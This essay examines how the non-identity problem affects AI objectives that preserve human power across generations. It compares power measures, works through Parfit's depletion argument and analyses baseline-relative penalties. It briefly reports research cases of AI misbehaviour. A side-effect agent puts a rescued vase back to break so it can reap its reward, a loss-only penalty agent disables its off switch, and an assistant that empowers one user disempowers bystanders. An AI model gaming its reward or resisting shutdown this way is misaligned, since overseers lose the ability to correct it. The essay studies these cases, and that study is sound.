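# The Non-Identity Problem for AI Objectives That Protect Human Power Across Generations

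## How an AI objective can measure human power

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about acts that affect who will exist. A policy can leave the people of the next century badly off without being worse for any of them, because those particular people would not have existed under any other policy. Philosophers have mostly discussed the puzzle in connection with having children and large environmental policies. It also bears on a proposal by some AI safety researchers that AI systems should preserve or increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of goals.

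An AI system that aims to protect human power has an *empowerment objective*. If the system acts on a large scale and over decades, its objective needs an *intergenerational term*, a part that counts the power of people not yet born. The system's actions will also change which people are born, which raises the non-identity problem. How the term can address this problem depends partly on how the objective measures power.

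### Why protect power instead of guessing what people want

The obvious way to build a helpful machine, which is to have it infer what a person wants and then help them get it, may not work well. In one standard model of this approach, the assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows, and the robot infers it from what the human does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the usual reasons for doubt. People pursue their goals badly, may not know what their goals are, and change them. A machine that optimises a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, add that behaviour does not determine goals even in principle, since several different goals can explain the same actions.

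A good parent faces a similar problem and tries to leave the child able to do many things rather than picking the child's career. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates several doors for a person who wants to reach place C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly infer that the person wants to reach B and open only that door. A robot that considers where the person could go opens the doors to both B and C. Opening every door would not give the person more places to go, because one door is too small for the person and another also leads to C.

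They then tested the idea in a simulated grid where a robot can move the heavy blocks surrounding a simulated person. With the person trapped in the centre, a robot that inferred the person's goal always succeeded when it considered only two goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither was correct, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. It typically failed by putting a block on the true goal. A robot that instead increased the person's reachable options succeeded every time, but the person took longer to reach the goal, averaging 4.8 steps against 2.57 when the other robot guessed correctly.

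*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to language models that help people write code. The assistant writes the predictable part of a program and stops where the next part becomes hard to predict, on the assumption that the programmer has a real choice to make there. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The study was small and the task narrow, but the training needed no feedback about what any user wanted.

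Others give the idea a larger role. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed it as a way to make precise the aims of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, such as protecting the human partner. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a fallback: the less confident a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favour keeping that person's future open. Heitzig and Potham also worry that automated decisions will gradually strip people of control, and an AI whose objective includes human power has a reason not to let that happen.

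### Power as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the oldest measure in this literature in *Empowerment* (2005), which came from outside AI safety. They wanted a single quantity that any organism could usefully seek. They thought that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options and more control. Counting available actions would not measure this, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have several.

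Their solution borrows from the theory of communication. A channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, and its capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the received signal can hold about the sent one. Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as a kind of sending. The agent's actions are the signal, the environment is the channel, and the agent's later sensor readings are what arrives. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel:

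empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, the average number of bits of information that S provides about A.

A person is in a room with two buttons and two doors. The red button opens the left door and the blue button opens the right one. If the person presses each button half the time, the open door shows which one they pressed. This gives 1 bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. No other way of pressing gives more, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons open the left door, the open door reveals nothing about the button, and empowerment is 0. If each button opens its own door nine times out of ten and the other door the rest of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

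The definition takes a maximum, so a person's habits do not affect their empowerment. Someone who always presses red still has 1 bit, because they could press blue. Much of the later work drops the maximum and uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the person's actual behavior, which is easier to estimate from data. By that measure, someone who always presses red has 0 bits. The difference matters here because "ability" ordinarily includes things a person could do but never does.

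The original definition also counts only effects you can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire but can never perceive that it fired, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment.

### Power as the number of goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to achieve goals, which is most of what people mean by power. They also object that it assumes a person who never makes mistakes. Their replacement measure has two steps.

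In the first step they treat a goal as a set of states of the world, those in which the person would have what they wanted. The AI does not ask which goal the person holds. It goes through a list of possible goals and asks, for each one, how well the person would do if they pursued it. To answer, the AI needs a model of how the world changes and a model of how people act when they have a given goal, mistakes included. The result for goal g in state s is the *goal-attainment capability* C:

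- C = 1 if g already holds in s.
- C = 0 if the process has ended and g does not hold.
- Otherwise C = γ × the average of C over the states that may come next.

The average depends on what the person would do to pursue g, what other people do and what the AI does. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away that the person reaches with probability 0.8 has C = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this rule from axioms, then choose the simplest version that fits, which they call a pragmatic choice.

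The second step turns the many values of C into one number for the person, the *individual power* I:

I = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which reduces the contribution of unreliable goals. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, so a goal that a person can secure for certain contributes 1 to the sum, while a goal with even odds contributes a quarter. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares two people. The first can choose between two certain outcomes and gets a sum of 2, which is 1 bit. The second can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes among them. This person has more possible outcomes but less control over them, and gets 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

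Suppose a woman has four possible goals. She is certain to be able to stay in her town and to train as a nurse, and she has an even chance of joining her sister abroad and a one-in-ten chance of winning local office. The squares of these probabilities sum to 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 2.26, so her power is log₂ 2.26, or about 1.18 bits. If an AI makes the move abroad certain, her power rises to 1.59 bits. If it instead raises her chance of election by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.6, her power rises only to 1.38 bits. For equal increases in probability, the measure would therefore steer an AI towards the goals that are already more likely. One of the axioms requires this, so a reader who thinks that long shots matter more will want to reject that axiom.

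The logarithm comes from a different axiom, which says that if two areas of someone's life do not interact, their total power across both should be the sum of their power in each. Three choices in one area and five in another make fifteen combinations, and the logarithm of fifteen is the sum of the logarithms of three and five.

For the two-button room, with one goal for each door and no discount for delay, the two measures compare as follows.

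| Wiring of the room | Channel capacity | I, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each button opens its own door | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each button opens its own door nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Both buttons open the left door | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A door opens at random, whatever the person presses | 0 bits | −1 bit |

The last row explains the preference for ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham interpret the top row as a case where the person has all the power and the bottom row as one where chance has all of it. They want the two values to be equally far from zero, which happens only when ζ = 2. This argument is more tidy than compelling. The negative value also depends on leaving the person's present situation off the list of goals. In the full theory, every state, including the current one, satisfies some goal on the list, which keeps I at 0 or above.

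The measures differ more when people make mistakes. Suppose a person picks from a menu where each item satisfies a different goal, and the person is more likely to choose wrongly as the menu gets longer. Channel capacity grows with every item because it doesn't account for these mistakes, while the measure I rises and then falls. With a standard model of noisy choice and a moderate level of skill (a rationality parameter of 3), Heitzig and Potham's formula peaks at 2.4 bits for a menu of about 19 items and gives about 1.5 bits for a menu of 100.

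If a person can secure any one of k goals for certain, then I = log₂ k. A figure in bits is therefore easiest to read as an equivalent number of assured goals: 6 bits amounts to 64, 10 bits to 1,024, 11 bits to 2,048 and 12 bits to 4,096. Losing one bit halves that number, however large or small it was.

The count's reliability depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham concede that some goals may have many more variants than others, or be much broader, and that this would distort the result. One solution is to treat every possible state of the world as its own goal, which removes the designer's discretion but makes the measure depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world.

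### What the number leaves out

A person's power can differ from their welfare. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more power even if it never leaves. If the agents were people, the one without a key could be content and the one with the key wretched. Heitzig and Potham (2025) call power essential for wellbeing, which may be true in general, but something can be essential to a good life without being the measure of it. A single choice can also reduce a person's power while serving their welfare, as when a pilot completes a flight by landing and gives up most of the places the aircraft could have gone.

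Some evidence suggests that people do not always object to losing control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality or lead the user to hand over value judgements and personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A thumbs-up is a poor proxy for welfare, and Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person's beliefs, values and actions, not by what the person is able to do. The finding is therefore indirect, but it is evidence against assuming that an AI that satisfies people will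 thereby keep them powerful.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. He calls a third condition *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. A figure in bits measures power-to, and it may fall very little when people are disenfranchised. If someone has 4,096 assured goals and an AI takes away the 96 that concern how society runs, their power falls only from 12 bits to 11.97. Bales mostly leaves open whether disempowerment is bad. It is reasonable to treat that question separately, since measuring power does not by itself establish how much power matters.

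A measure of one person's power does not settle whose power the AI should count. Yang and colleagues trained simulated assistants to increase one user's effective empowerment in small grid worlds that also held a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less control than under a reference assistant. This usually happened without any malicious design, because the objective did not include the bystander's power. Heitzig and Potham include everyone, using a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power. They say little about people who do not yet exist, beyond remarking that issues of population ethics are likely to arise when such a system operates on a very large scale.

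### Four options for an AI that affects who is born

A small example raises those issues. An AI manages the land, energy and savings of a settlement of four people and can follow any of four policies. Under SPEND, the present people use resources freely and their four successors inherit what remains. Under KEEP, the present people hold back and four successors inherit much more. Under GROW, the present people hold back by the same amount, but the savings support sixteen successors, each with less than a successor has under KEEP. Under END, the present people use resources freely and nobody comes after them.

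| Option | Present people | Power of each | Later people | Power of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEND | 4 | 12 bits | 4 | 6 bits |
| KEEP | 4 | 11 bits | 4 | 10 bits |
| GROW | 4 | 11 bits | 16 | 6 bits |
| END | 4 | 12 bits | none | – |

The same four present people exist in every option. No later person exists under more than one of SPEND, KEEP and GROW, because each policy changes who has children with whom and when. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured a human life in bits. Each figure is a person's level of power throughout life, and the AI knows all of them for certain. Since power is not welfare, the example also assumes that every life in it is worth living, including the lives at 6 bits.

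Because the scale is logarithmic, a small difference in bits can be a large difference in assured goals. Moving from SPEND to KEEP lowers each present person's power by one bit, which halves their assured goals from 4,096 to 2,048. The later people who would exist under KEEP have 1,024 assured goals each, while those who would exist under SPEND have 64.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorts choices by who would exist in each outcome, and how many. In a *same-number case*, the outcomes contain the same number of people, but some or all of the people are different. The choice between SPEND and KEEP is a same-number case, with eight people in each outcome. Parfit would call it mixed, because the four present people exist in both. In a *different-number case*, the outcomes contain different numbers of people.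 Every other pairing of the four options is a different-number case, since GROW contains twenty people and END only four. Parfit thought that different-number cases raise the hardest questions, and an AI with influence over a whole society would rarely face any other kind.

An intergenerational term needs some rule for comparing outcomes whose people differ, and there are three main candidates.

- On a *narrow person-affecting* view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person, in line with the intuition that "what is bad must be bad for someone", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes it from Parfit.
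- An *impersonal* view ranks outcomes by how much power they contain and how it is spread, whoever has it.
- A *wide person-affecting* view, which Parfit came to favour, counts being brought into a good existence as a benefit to the person concerned, so that benefits to different possible people can be compared.

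## Why lowering future people's power may harm no one

On a narrow person-affecting view, SPEND may be no worse than KEEP, even though it leaves each later person with 64 assured goals instead of 1,024. The reasoning comes from the Depletion case in *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984), in which a community must either use up certain resources or conserve them. Compared with conserving them, using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, because people have to find substitutes.

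In Lesser Depletion, the first of Parfit's two versions, the people who live after those two centuries are still much better off than people are now. In the second, Greater Depletion, they live about as well as the present community will on average over the next century. The resources matter only because they affect what people can do and how well they live. Parfit would see no objection if the community used up a resource but invented technology that left its successors the same range of opportunities, so the case is easy to restate in terms of power.

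It is hard to find anyone whom the depletion makes worse off. The people of the poorer centuries have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Parfit concludes that the choice to deplete is worse for no one who ever lives, though he still thinks it is bad. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) credits Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with discovering the argument independently. He describes it as leading to the surprising conclusion that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of any generation beyond, at most, the next few.

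Applied to SPEND and KEEP, the argument has five premises, one of which follows from the two before it, and a conclusion.

1. The AI's choice changes when people conceive children, and with whom.
2. A child from a different conception is a different person.
3. So the later people under SPEND would never have existed under KEEP.
4. Existing with 6 bits of power is not worse for them than never existing.
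5. An outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
6. So SPEND is not worse than KEEP.

The argument also depends on SPEND not being worse for any of the four present people, each of whom has one bit more under it. Premise (5) states only a necessary condition for an outcome to be worse, so it can be used to show that SPEND is not worse, but not that it is better.

### How one choice changes who is born

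Premise (1) can be true even if an AI never interferes with anyone's family plans. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both of them get to places for the rest of the day. They delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people affect others in turn. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they have a different child, and everything that child does is partly a result of the decision to stop and help.

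Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity depends on an act rises with each generation, although some philosophers have assumed that an act's effects die away. Parfit thinks that one or two centuries after a community chooses between two policies, nobody living there would have been born if it had chosen the other. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

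In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) call an act *identity-affecting* if it changes which people ever exist. They estimate that an act which alters 700,000 days of people's lives in any way has probably changed a conception. This estimate looks cautious, because if each person produces one child in a lifetime of 75 years, or about 27,000 days, then 700,000 days contain about 26 conceptions.

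A widely used AI system would pass that threshold quickly. Suppose an assistant has 100 million daily users and shifts the timing of each user's day by a few seconds, for example by giving a longer answer or suggesting a shorter route. It alters 100 million person-days every day, which is enough to change more than 140 conceptions by MacAskill and Mogensen's figure and more than 3,000 by the less cautious count. The AI that runs the settlement would affect each person more, since it decides how much fuel is available for travel, who works which shift and when a couple can afford a house.

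A rough calculation shows how the change spreads to nearly everyone. A person can exist under both policies only if both parents do and the policy choice doesn't disturb the conception. Suppose couples form at random and the choice disturbs only one in ten conceptions between parents who exist either way. The share of people who exist under both policies is then 90% in the first generation, and in each later generation it is 0.9 times the square of the previous share. Over the next five generations it falls to 73%, 48%, 21%, 4% and 0.1%. At 30 years per generation, the share reaches 0.1% in 180 years, in line with Parfit's guess.

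The process would be slower for a single ordinary act, such as a drive to the supermarket. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone the act affects also owes their existence to it. Until then, the act can harm people who would have existed anyway. In Parfit's example of a plain harm of this kind, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and it wounds a child a hundred years later.

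Many children born in the early years of an AI's policy would have existed under the alternative too. If the policy leaves each of them with 4 fewer bits of power, it is worse for them in the ordinary sense. The settlement example leaves such children out by assuming that no later person exists under more than one policy. Premise (1) is very plausible for people born two centuries from now, but it applies to only some of those born in the next decade or two.

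### Whether a different conception makes a different person

Kavka wrote of the *precariousness* of existence, meaning that each of us could easily never have existed. Whether this is true depends on what makes someone the person they are. On the *origin view*, each person could only have grown from the particular egg and sperm that produced them. Immanuel Kant, for instance, could not have grown from any other pair of cells. Identical twins show that one pair can produce two people, but the argument requires only that a different pair would produce a different person.

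Parfit relies on the weaker claim that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would in fact never have existed. A conception more than a month away would involve a different egg as well as a different sperm, and Parfit thinks that on every plausible theory of identity the child would then be a different person. A delay of a few seconds would change only the sperm, so the resulting child would share some of the actual child's genes. Parfit avoids deciding whether that child would be the same person.

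Greaves's example and MacAskill and Mogensen's both depend on very short delays, so they need the stronger claim. Someone who accepts only Parfit's version should expect the change to spread more slowly, mainly by altering who meets whom and by shifting conceptions by months. It would still spread, because on both versions, a child whose parents would otherwise never have met would not have existed.

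Some philosophers reject even the weaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is that the very same child could have had a different genome. Dasgupta argues that there are many entities in the vicinity of any child, and that the puzzle arises because two claims in the argument are true of different entities. Wrigley and Meacham replace strict identity across outcomes with a looser relation between *counterparts*.

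A defender of the same-child proposal may have to accept that your father's first child could have been you even if he had never met your mother and the child had different genes and a different birthday. A philosopher can construct a theory on which this is true, but we would need a reason to believe the theory other than wanting to escape the puzzle. Premise (2) therefore seems more plausible than its denial.

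A designer could also deny the premise by accident. Heitzig and Potham calculate power for each human in a set that is part of the AI's model and does not vary with what the AI does. If the designer enters the four successors as persons 5 to 8 under both SPEND and KEEP, the software will record a loss of 4 bits for each of them, even though the successors under SPEND are different people from those under KEEP.

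### Whether SPEND made these people more likely to exist

If premises (1) and (2) are true, the later people under SPEND seem to owe their existence to SPEND. The philosopher Melinda Roberts thinks that many versions of the non-identity argument go wrong around this point. In *Why Wear Blinders* (Roberts 2019), she describes Warren, who is about to create a child by in vitro fertilisation. Just before the sperm reaches the egg, he adds a chemical that will impair the child, perhaps because someone has paid him $100. If he had not added the chemical, he would have thrown away the contents of the dish. The child, Percy, has a life worth living that he would not otherwise have had.

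Warren seems to have harmed Percy, since Warren could have left out the chemical and let fertilisation go ahead. Roberts takes such cases to show that we should consider all of an agent's options. How well off the agent *could* have made someone may matter more than how well off that person *would* have been if the agent had acted differently.

Roberts also makes an argument from probability, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It can be applied to Ada, one possible later person in the settlement. Before the AI chooses, nobody can tell which sperm will meet which egg, so Ada has the same tiny chance of existing, say one in a billion, under SPEND and KEEP. If she exists, she has 6 bits under SPEND and 10 under KEEP, so KEEP offers her the better prospect. No law of physics prevents the same two cells from meeting at the same moment if the AI follows KEEP.

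This is a good reply to anyone who claims that SPEND benefits the people who live under it. As far as anyone could tell beforehand, Ada was just as likely to exist under KEEP, and she would have had more power.

However, the chances are equal only for an agent that cannot predict who will be conceived. An AI with a detailed enough model of a small settlement might predict some conceptions, and would then know that certain people will exist only under SPEND. It would be strange if better forecasting removed the reason to conserve.

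Each possible person's expected loss is also tiny. Ada's is 4 bits multiplied by one in a billion, which seems far too little to explain what is wrong with SPEND. The losses become large only when we add them up over everyone who might exist. Each policy produces four later people, so the possible people's chances of existing sum to 4, and their total expected loss is 4 × 4 = 16 bits. This is the difference between later people's total power under KEEP (40 bits) and under SPEND (24 bits). We could get the same figure directly by adding up power impersonally, without mentioning Ada.

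The reply also works only if the number of people is the same under both policies. GROW produces sixteen later people and KEEP produces four, so on average each possible person is four times as likely to exist under GROW, but would have 6 bits of power instead of 10. To decide which policy gives Ada the better prospect, we would have to weigh a higher chance of existing against having less power if she does exist. The reply was attractive partly because it avoided that comparison.

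Finally, in some cases the person could not have existed without the disadvantage. Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have conceived from a different egg, so waiting could not have given this child a better start. Roberts accepts that such cases are different. She thinks a woman may conceive a blind child now even if she could have taken pills for two months and then conceived a different, sighted child. If an AI lowered later people's power by encouraging much earlier parenthood, Roberts's reply might not support a complaint from those people.

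### Comparing 6 bits with never existing

Parfit defends the welfare version of premise (4) without deciding whether causing someone to exist can benefit them. If the people of the poorer centuries have lives worth living, existing is not worse for them than never existing, even if it cannot be a benefit. If it can, they have benefited.

Whether a life is worth living depends on welfare, which a measure of power in bits does not capture. A welfare scale can have a neutral level, with lives worth living above it and lives worse than nothing below it. Zero on the power scale means only that one outcome is assured and the person has no alternative. Heitzig and Potham call the bit between zero and one a person's "last bit of choice".

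A person with zero bits has no control over what happens, but their life may be good or bad. A patient under permanent, pleasant sedation and a prisoner in constant pain could both have zero bits. Since the measure never falls below zero, it cannot represent a life that is worse than no life at all. Someone in agony who can still secure any one of 64 goals has 6 bits, the same as the later people under SPEND.

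An AI that tracks only power therefore cannot check whether the welfare version of premise (4) is true. The settlement example avoids this problem by assuming that every life is worth living. In practice, the AI would need a separate measure of welfare to detect when that assumption fails.

Someone who never exists has no level of power, not even zero bits. Heitzig and Potham define power for the humans in the AI's model, using what each would do to pursue a goal, and a person who is never conceived does nothing. A programmer could force the formula to produce a number by keeping such people in the set of humans, but that number would reflect only goals that come true without them. Treating it as a level of power could make a life with 6 bits look like a gain of up to 6 bits over never existing.

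If "worse" in premise (4) means "having less power", the premise is true because there is no level to compare with the 6 bits, and it would be equally true at 1 bit or zero. Parfit's welfare argument no longer applies once depletion is so severe that later lives are not worth living. The power argument has no such limit, since an AI could leave later people with no control over anything without giving any of them less power than they would otherwise have had.

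The philosopher David Heyd similarly denies that we can compare someone's welfare with what it would be if they had never existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that creating a child cannot make things worse for that child, even if its life is less than worth having. But he puts such choices in a separate category, the *genethical*, in which an act is neither permissible nor wrong.

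Some of Heyd's remarks suggest a stronger view, on which an agent cannot make things worse for a person if the agent controls whether that person exists at all. A couple would then not make things worse for a child by giving it a poor life, even if they could have given the same child a better one, because they could also have had no child. The AI in the settlement has the same control because it can choose END. SPEND would therefore not be worse for the later people even if the same four people would also have existed under KEEP, and premises (1) to (3) would be unnecessary. I find few reasons in the case itself to accept a view this strong.

 

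Many people will reject Heyd's position because of what it implies about a life of torment. Parfit agrees with Heyd that never existing could not be good or bad for anyone, but he denies that a life is bad only by comparison with an alternative. If Sam suffers for fifty years, the suffering is bad for him, and that is enough to make it worse that he exists. Parfit says the same about good lives, which are good for the people who live them.

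This move is harder to make with power. Pain is bad in itself, but having 64 assured goals does not seem to be, and whether 64 counts as few or many depends on what we compare it with. A defender of the later people under SPEND must therefore compare them with someone, and premise (3) rules out comparing them with themselves under KEEP.

### Whether an outcome can be worse for no one

Premise (5) is attractive because it seems odd to call something bad if it is bad for nobody. The law of negligence reflects a similar idea. If a doctor fails to warn a couple about a genetic disorder and they have a child with it, a claim on the child's behalf is called a claim for *wrongful life*. It requires proof that the negligence left the child worse off, but without the negligence the couple would have had a different child or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most courts have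 felt forced to deny such claims.

Parfit distinguishes the Narrow Telic Principle, premise (5), that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, from the Narrow Deontic Principle, that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. Designers need a view about the first principle to write an AI objective that ranks possible futures, and about the second to write a list of forbidden actions. Someone can accept one principle without the other. David Boonin, for example, grants that choices that are worse for no one can make things go worse, but denies that they are wrong.

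Parfit rejects both principles because of cases like the following. A large community chooses a cheap energy policy that increases global warming. Several centuries later, the resulting floods, droughts, heatwaves and hurricanes kill many people. Those people would not have existed under the more expensive policy, so the cheap policy is not worse even for the people who die. Parfit thinks the policy could clearly still make things go worse.

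A supporter of premise (5) could answer that this only restates the conclusion in a more disturbing form. But a conclusion that is very hard to believe is evidence against its premises, and premise (5) has less independent support than the others. Premise (1) rests on facts about reproduction, premise (2) on a view of identity that is hard to give up, and the welfare version of premise (4) on an assumption built into the example.

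The objection is weaker when the loss is one of power. If the later people under SPEND are content, some readers may not mind much that they have 64 assured goals instead of 1,024. It is harder to be indifferent if the later people have zero bits and control nothing, but premise (5) implies the same conclusion in that case.

Designers who choose a narrow person-affecting intergenerational term accept premise (5), so they must conclude that SPEND is no worse if the rest of the argument holds. Those who choose an impersonal or wide person-affecting term reject the premise. Designers could also keep its wording but let "someone" refer to a role that different people can fill, such as a member of the next generation. Or they could give everyone who comes to exist a claim to some minimum of power, whether or not that person could have had more.

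## Counting only people who exist whatever the AI does

A designer who accepts premise (5), that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, can turn it into an intergenerational term. The AI compares the results of an action with a *baseline*, often what would happen if it did nothing, and adds up what each person loses:

loss of action a = sum of (I(h, b) − I(h, a)) over every person h who exists both in the baseline b and after a

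Here I(h, b) is the power of person h in the baseline, in bits, and a gain counts as a negative loss. The AI prefers the action with the lowest total loss. The sum leaves out anyone who exists only in the baseline or only after the action, because they have no second level of power to compare.

Suppose the people of the settlement would use their resources freely without the AI, so that SPEND is the baseline. KEEP and GROW each leave the four present people with one bit less per person, a total loss of 4. SPEND and END have a loss of 0 and tie for best. If KEEP is the baseline instead, every total falls by 4 and the order stays the same. The AI ranks four successors with 64 assured goals each equal to no successors at all, and ranks both above four successors with 1,024 each.

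Parfit imagines a similar ending on a larger scale. People discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone takes it, and human history ends when they die. On the narrow view, this is no worse than if humanity had continued, because it is worse for nobody. An AI with the narrow term might even recommend the treatment, because a longer life would probably give each present person more power.

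### Who is on the list

The formula compares two outcomes at a time. A designer could instead use one list of people for every comparison. The list might contain the people alive now, the people who will exist whatever the AI chooses, or the people who will actually exist.

In the settlement, the people alive now are the only ones who exist under every option. In other cases, someone not yet alive can also exist under every option, such as a child who will be conceived next week at a moment that none of the options would disturb. But no child conceived later would exist under an option like END. An AI with the power to prevent all births would therefore have to leave out everyone not yet conceived, even if it would never use that power.

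A smaller case shows the difference between the lists more clearly. An AI runs a clinic that stores one sperm cell and one egg from a woman called Rosa. Together, the two cells could produce a particular child, Bea. The AI has three options.

| Option | Rosa's power | Bea's power |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 11.5 bits | – |
| Child without support | 12 bits | 6 bits |
| Child with support | 11 bits | 10 bits |

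Whether an AI counts only people alive now or only people who exist under all three options, it counts only Rosa, so it chooses the child without support. It could have given Bea 4 more bits by leaving Rosa with one fewer. The non-identity problem does not justify the AI's choice, because Bea would have existed either way and would have been better off under the alternative.

If the AI counts everyone who will actually exist, Bea counts only if she is born, so the ranking depends on the AI's own choice. If it chooses no child, only Rosa counts, and the option without support ranks above the option with support. If it creates Bea, her 4 bits outweigh Rosa's one and the order reverses. The AI therefore can't use the ranking to choose, because it would have to know its choice before it could rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that actual people have a special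 moral status *moral actualism*, and cites Hare and Roberts for arguments against it.

The original formula avoids this circle, but it always makes the AI prefer some option other than the baseline. If the baseline is no child, the loss is lowest with a child and no support. If the baseline is a child without support, the loss is lowest with a child and support. If the baseline is a child with support, the loss is lowest with no child.

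### How quickly the counted group shrinks

If the AI counts only people who have already been conceived, it gives no weight to anything that happens after the last of them dies. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so the AI's objective covers about the next 120 years unless medicine extends the human lifespan. The damage in Parfit's Depletion case begins after two centuries, when none of these people are left.

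Most of the list disappears much sooner. The world has a little over 8 billion people, and each year roughly 130 million are born and a little over 60 million die. Deaths remove less than 1% of the counted group in the first year, and the rate rises as the group ages. After ten years, about 1.3 billion people, or one in seven of those alive, will not count. If births continue at the same pace, after forty years about 5 billion people will not count, roughly half of a world population of perhaps 10 billion. After eighty years the AI will count only people over 80, who make up about 2% of the population today, although their share is growing.

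Also counting children whose conception the AI does not affect would help for a few generations at most. In the rough model used earlier, the share of people who exist under both policies being compared falls to 0.1% within 180 years.

Having the AI update its list every year to include the newly born would not protect the later people in the settlement. They are not on the list when the AI chooses SPEND. By the time they join it, the resources are gone from the baseline as well as from every option, so their low power does not count as a loss. The AI could run down the settlement generation after generation without recording a loss to anyone.

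### Penalties that measure the AI's own options

Baselines already play a large part in research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because its instructions never mentioned vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the AI's reward for its task. To calculate it, they ask how easily the AI could reach each possible state of the world. Reachability is 1 for the present state, lower for states that take more steps to reach, and 0 for states the AI can no longer reach. The penalty is the average drop in reachability compared with the baseline:

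penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

An AI that pushes a box into a corner receives a larger penalty than one that pushes it along a wall, because it can never get the box out of the corner and so loses access to more states.

The choice of baseline changes what the AI does. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An AI that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. In a second world, the AI earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the AI never acted, the vase is broken there, so the AI saves the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results with a *stepwise*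 baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

They note a remaining flaw. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a settlement would collapse without the AI that runs it, almost any policy might look harmless by comparison.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of other goals that the AI might have had. Their *attainable utility preservation* penalises any change in how well the AI could pursue those goals:

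penalty = sum over the other goals of |attainable value after the action − attainable value after doing nothing|

The penalty is meant to keep the AI able to pursue the right goal in case its designers gave it the wrong one and want to correct it later. The list of goals does not need to include the right one. In simple simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an AI that avoids being switched off gains ability compared with one that lets it happen. A version that penalised only losses disabled its off switch.

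Neither formula includes a person. As Heitzig and Potham point out, both measure what an action forecloses from the AI's perspective, not what humans are able to do. The non-identity problem therefore does not arise in its usual form. It appears as soon as a designer replaces the list of goals with a list of people and the AI's abilities with theirs:

penalty = sum over people of |power after the action − power in the baseline|

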